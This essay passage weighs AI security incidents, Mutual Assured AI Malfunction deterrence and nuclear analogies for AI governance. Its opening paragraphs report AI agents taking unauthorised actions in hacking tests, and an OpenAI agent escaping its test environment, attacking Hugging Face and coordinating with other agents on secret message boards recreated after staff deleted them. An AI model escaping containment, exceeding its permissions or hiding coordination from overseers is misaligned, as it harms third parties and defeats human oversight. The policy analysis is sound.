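Computer security provides the most direct evidence about good and bad AI, much of it from 2026. During tests of their hacking ability, AI agents based on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot took unauthorised actions, according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*. An OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that its agents had coordinated the escape on secret message boards and recreated the boards after staff deleted them. Chan and Ortutay (2026) point out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model hacked another company only days before Zuckerberg published his essay.

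Both camps can cite the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face analysed its records of the attack with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, because closed commercial AI tools treated the records as possibly malicious. This supports Zuckerberg's argument that open models help defenders. But the attacker was a closed model whose owner had meant to contain it, which supports Bengio's point that good intentions are not enough. The episode is weak evidence about what would happen if thousands of people used such models to attack on purpose.

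Zuckerberg expects defenders to win permanently once AI has made most of the world's software verifiably secure. He may be right eventually. But in the earlier model of software flaws, the attacker does best when each side has found about half of them, and better AI brings the world to that stage before it makes most software secure.

Defenders also have to install repairs for the flaws they find. Microsoft released a repair for a serious weakness in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, a self-copying program called WannaCry used the same weakness to attack more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Their owners hadn't installed the repair. If AI finds flaws faster than hospitals and water companies can update their machines, attackers may still succeed against them even when defenders have equally good AI.

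One response is to give defenders a head start. Platformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic first offered their strongest hacking models to selected defenders. In August 2026, OpenAI also paused some internal work on a newer model, Astra, that might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Zuckerberg would instead give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that the public release isn't delayed. Either approach could help, but WannaCry suggests a lead of a few weeks won't protect everyone.

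Even a very bad cyberattack is a poor match for nuclear war because computers run different software, some equipment works without a network, and people can restore data from backups. A long power grid failure across many countries could kill a great many people, but an attacker would probably have to break into many separate systems and keep engineers from restoring them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

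Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also adapted nuclear deterrence to the race between governments, in what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. They expect that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could develop weapons that put every rival at its mercy, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear arsenals. Rivals wouldn't trust a promise not to do this, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expected sabotage would hesitate to begin.

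The sabotage could escalate from espionage and cyberattacks to secretly corrupting a model, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. States would tell one another which activities they would not tolerate, chiefly fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. Governments would also avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals took it as preparation to race ahead. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences followed similar logic.

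Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) themselves stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM states act first, as the United States and Israel did against Iran's nuclear plants. Sabotage also works even if the victim never learns who did it. MAIM only has to last some years, until governments can agree on inspections.

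The difference matters for whether the threat deters anyone. Suppose a state would gain G by winning the race and lose L if sabotage wrecked its project, and that sabotage succeeds with probability p. Racing pays as long as

(1 − p) × G > p × L

If G is 1,000 and L is 50, sabotage has to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to make racing a bad bet. In the earlier example of nuclear deterrence, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation was enough because retaliation would have destroyed the attacker's cities, whereas MAIM threatens only the project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND made the same objection, arguing that stopping voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as being sabotaged, so it may as well race.

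Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The threat would force that state to spend money on protection, slow it down and steer it away from the riskiest methods. If it continued anyway, its rivals would know how determined it was and could consider stronger measures. This is a good argument that MAIM would cause some delay, but the outcome would then depend on how far the rivals are willing to escalate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become hard to sabotage by cyberattack, only the threat of missiles will be left, and the situation will be dangerously unstable.

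*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to compare the two kinds of standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where I is the cost of the attack, D the damage from retaliation, and π the chance of disarming the enemy completely. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, the prize must exceed about 120 if π is 90 per cent, and 9,100 if π is 10 per cent. More destructive weapons therefore make both sides more careful. In a race to AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work), the side that holds back gets no such protection. If the leader succeeds, the follower is at its mercy, and if the leader loses control of its AI, the follower suffers too. A more dangerous technology then gives neither side a reason to stop alone. This supports the diagnosis behind MAIM, which tries to add the punishment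 that the race lacks, though not necessarily the remedy.

Other critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but not a better training method. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that stability requires each side to see the other's projects clearly and be able to sabotage them, but notes that governments could improve both abilities. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points to an older version of the idea from 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international halt to frontier AI development and said participating countries should be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. Any such plan assumes that outsiders can spot a dangerous project and stop it before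 it produces a smarter system.

The timing is uncertain as well. Hendrycks and Khoja think autonomous research would take months to years to reach superintelligence, leaving time to respond, but David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days to weeks. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that either country could get decisively ahead, since American and Chinese models are only months apart. Companies already face commercial pressure to cross the red line, too. Zuckerberg writes that any company that doesn't let its AI direct a substantial share of its computers towards self-improvement will fall behind.

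Iran is a less encouraging precedent than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, because inspectors have been unable to check its enriched uranium since the bombing. An attack on a data centre could similarly drive an AI project into hiding, and copies of a model's weights are much easier to hide than uranium.

Some analysts draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less reason to attack it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Cold War history alone can't settle whether data centres should be protected or left vulnerable. Missile submarines made the nuclear standoff safer because they could survive an attack, but the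 treaty limiting missile defences also made it safer, by leaving cities exposed.

### What researchers borrow from nuclear history

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI, and reviewed 43 of them. They cover the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and safety rules within a country.

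These works discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency more than any other institution. Supporters of this model want an AI agency that sets standards, inspects and helps countries share the benefits. Most of the works also describe serious problems with copying it. The agency has trouble enforcing its own rules, software changes faster than institutions do, and governments don't agree about the dangers of AI the way they did about the dangers of the bomb after Hiroshima.

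Because software is hard to inspect, many researchers would control chips instead, as governments control fissile material. One proposal, "Chips for Peace", would have leading countries regulate their own AI companies, share the benefits widely, and withhold chips from countries that stay out. It is modelled on President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s. Mauricio Baker, a researcher who studied arms-control inspections, thinks verifying an AI agreement could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones, provided governments focus on hardware and develop the methods early.

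Many of the other lessons come from failures. Several authors conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the wartime bomb project. He infers that an AI company shouldn't put off safety work until just before it succeeds and rely on secrecy to give it time, because the main ideas would leak and competitors would be close behind. In a model of technology races that borrows from nuclear strategy, spending more on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

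The proposed domestic rules are less dramatic and probably easier to adopt. They include requiring developers to show in advance that a system's risks are below a set limit, as nuclear plant operators must, and to report accidents and near misses. These proposals borrow from nuclear power regulation, though, and don't depend on whether AI resembles a nuclear weapon.

Hatz's review included only works that drew on nuclear history in some depth and made recommendations for AI. Works that reject the comparison outright were unlikely to qualify, so the review doesn't show how many experts find it useful.

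### Is AI a normal technology?

The most common objection in the literature is that a nuclear weapon has one purpose while AI has thousands. The same model can write a school timetable, design a drug and look for security flaws in a bank's software. A government can ban private uranium enrichment without affecting most people much, but strict limits on AI would affect hospitals, shops and schools. Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. An agreement between states would therefore have to bind firms that compete with one another and can move people and data across borders.

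In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and under human control. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Methods can advance very fast while working practices change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are careful. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a clever system can do only as much as people and institutions allow.

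They doubt that restricting models will prevent misuse for long, because the knowledge spreads and the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. Models also often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since an email that tricks someone into giving up a password may look just like an ordinary business message. They would therefore put most defences where the harm would occur, for example in email filters, in bank checks and at DNA suppliers. They fear that concentrating AI in a few companies would make society more fragile, because a single failure or theft would do more damage. If the danger turns out to be smaller than feared, better security and public health will still be worth having, while a system of strict controls might be hard to undo.

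Much of this is convincing, particularly for ordinary crime. The argument from slow adoption is weaker for attacks. A hospital may need years to adopt a new AI system, but a hacker can start using one without anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that attackers face their own obstacles, such as obtaining materials and getting past existing defences. Whether those obstacles would stop an attacker depends on the kind of attack. Their remedy, resilience, suits threats that society can survive and learn from, but it would have to work the first time against a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release.

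Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on different grounds, arguing that researchers can use it without assuming that AI is like a bomb. Nuclear strategy gives them precise terms for describing a rivalry, and they can learn what to avoid from plans that failed. They also learn something when they find that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. Bold proposals for AI are easier to discuss because governments seriously discussed international ownership of nuclear plants in 1946.

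That defence makes the comparison almost impossible to refute, since it counts as useful whether or not it fits. A fairer test is whether it leads to advice that people wouldn't otherwise have reached. The comparison between chips and uranium passes this test. Girish Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that there is no nuclear equivalent of a trained model whose weights can leak. A government that copied nuclear controls would count the chips and might neglect the weights, but it would guard both once it saw where the comparison fails.
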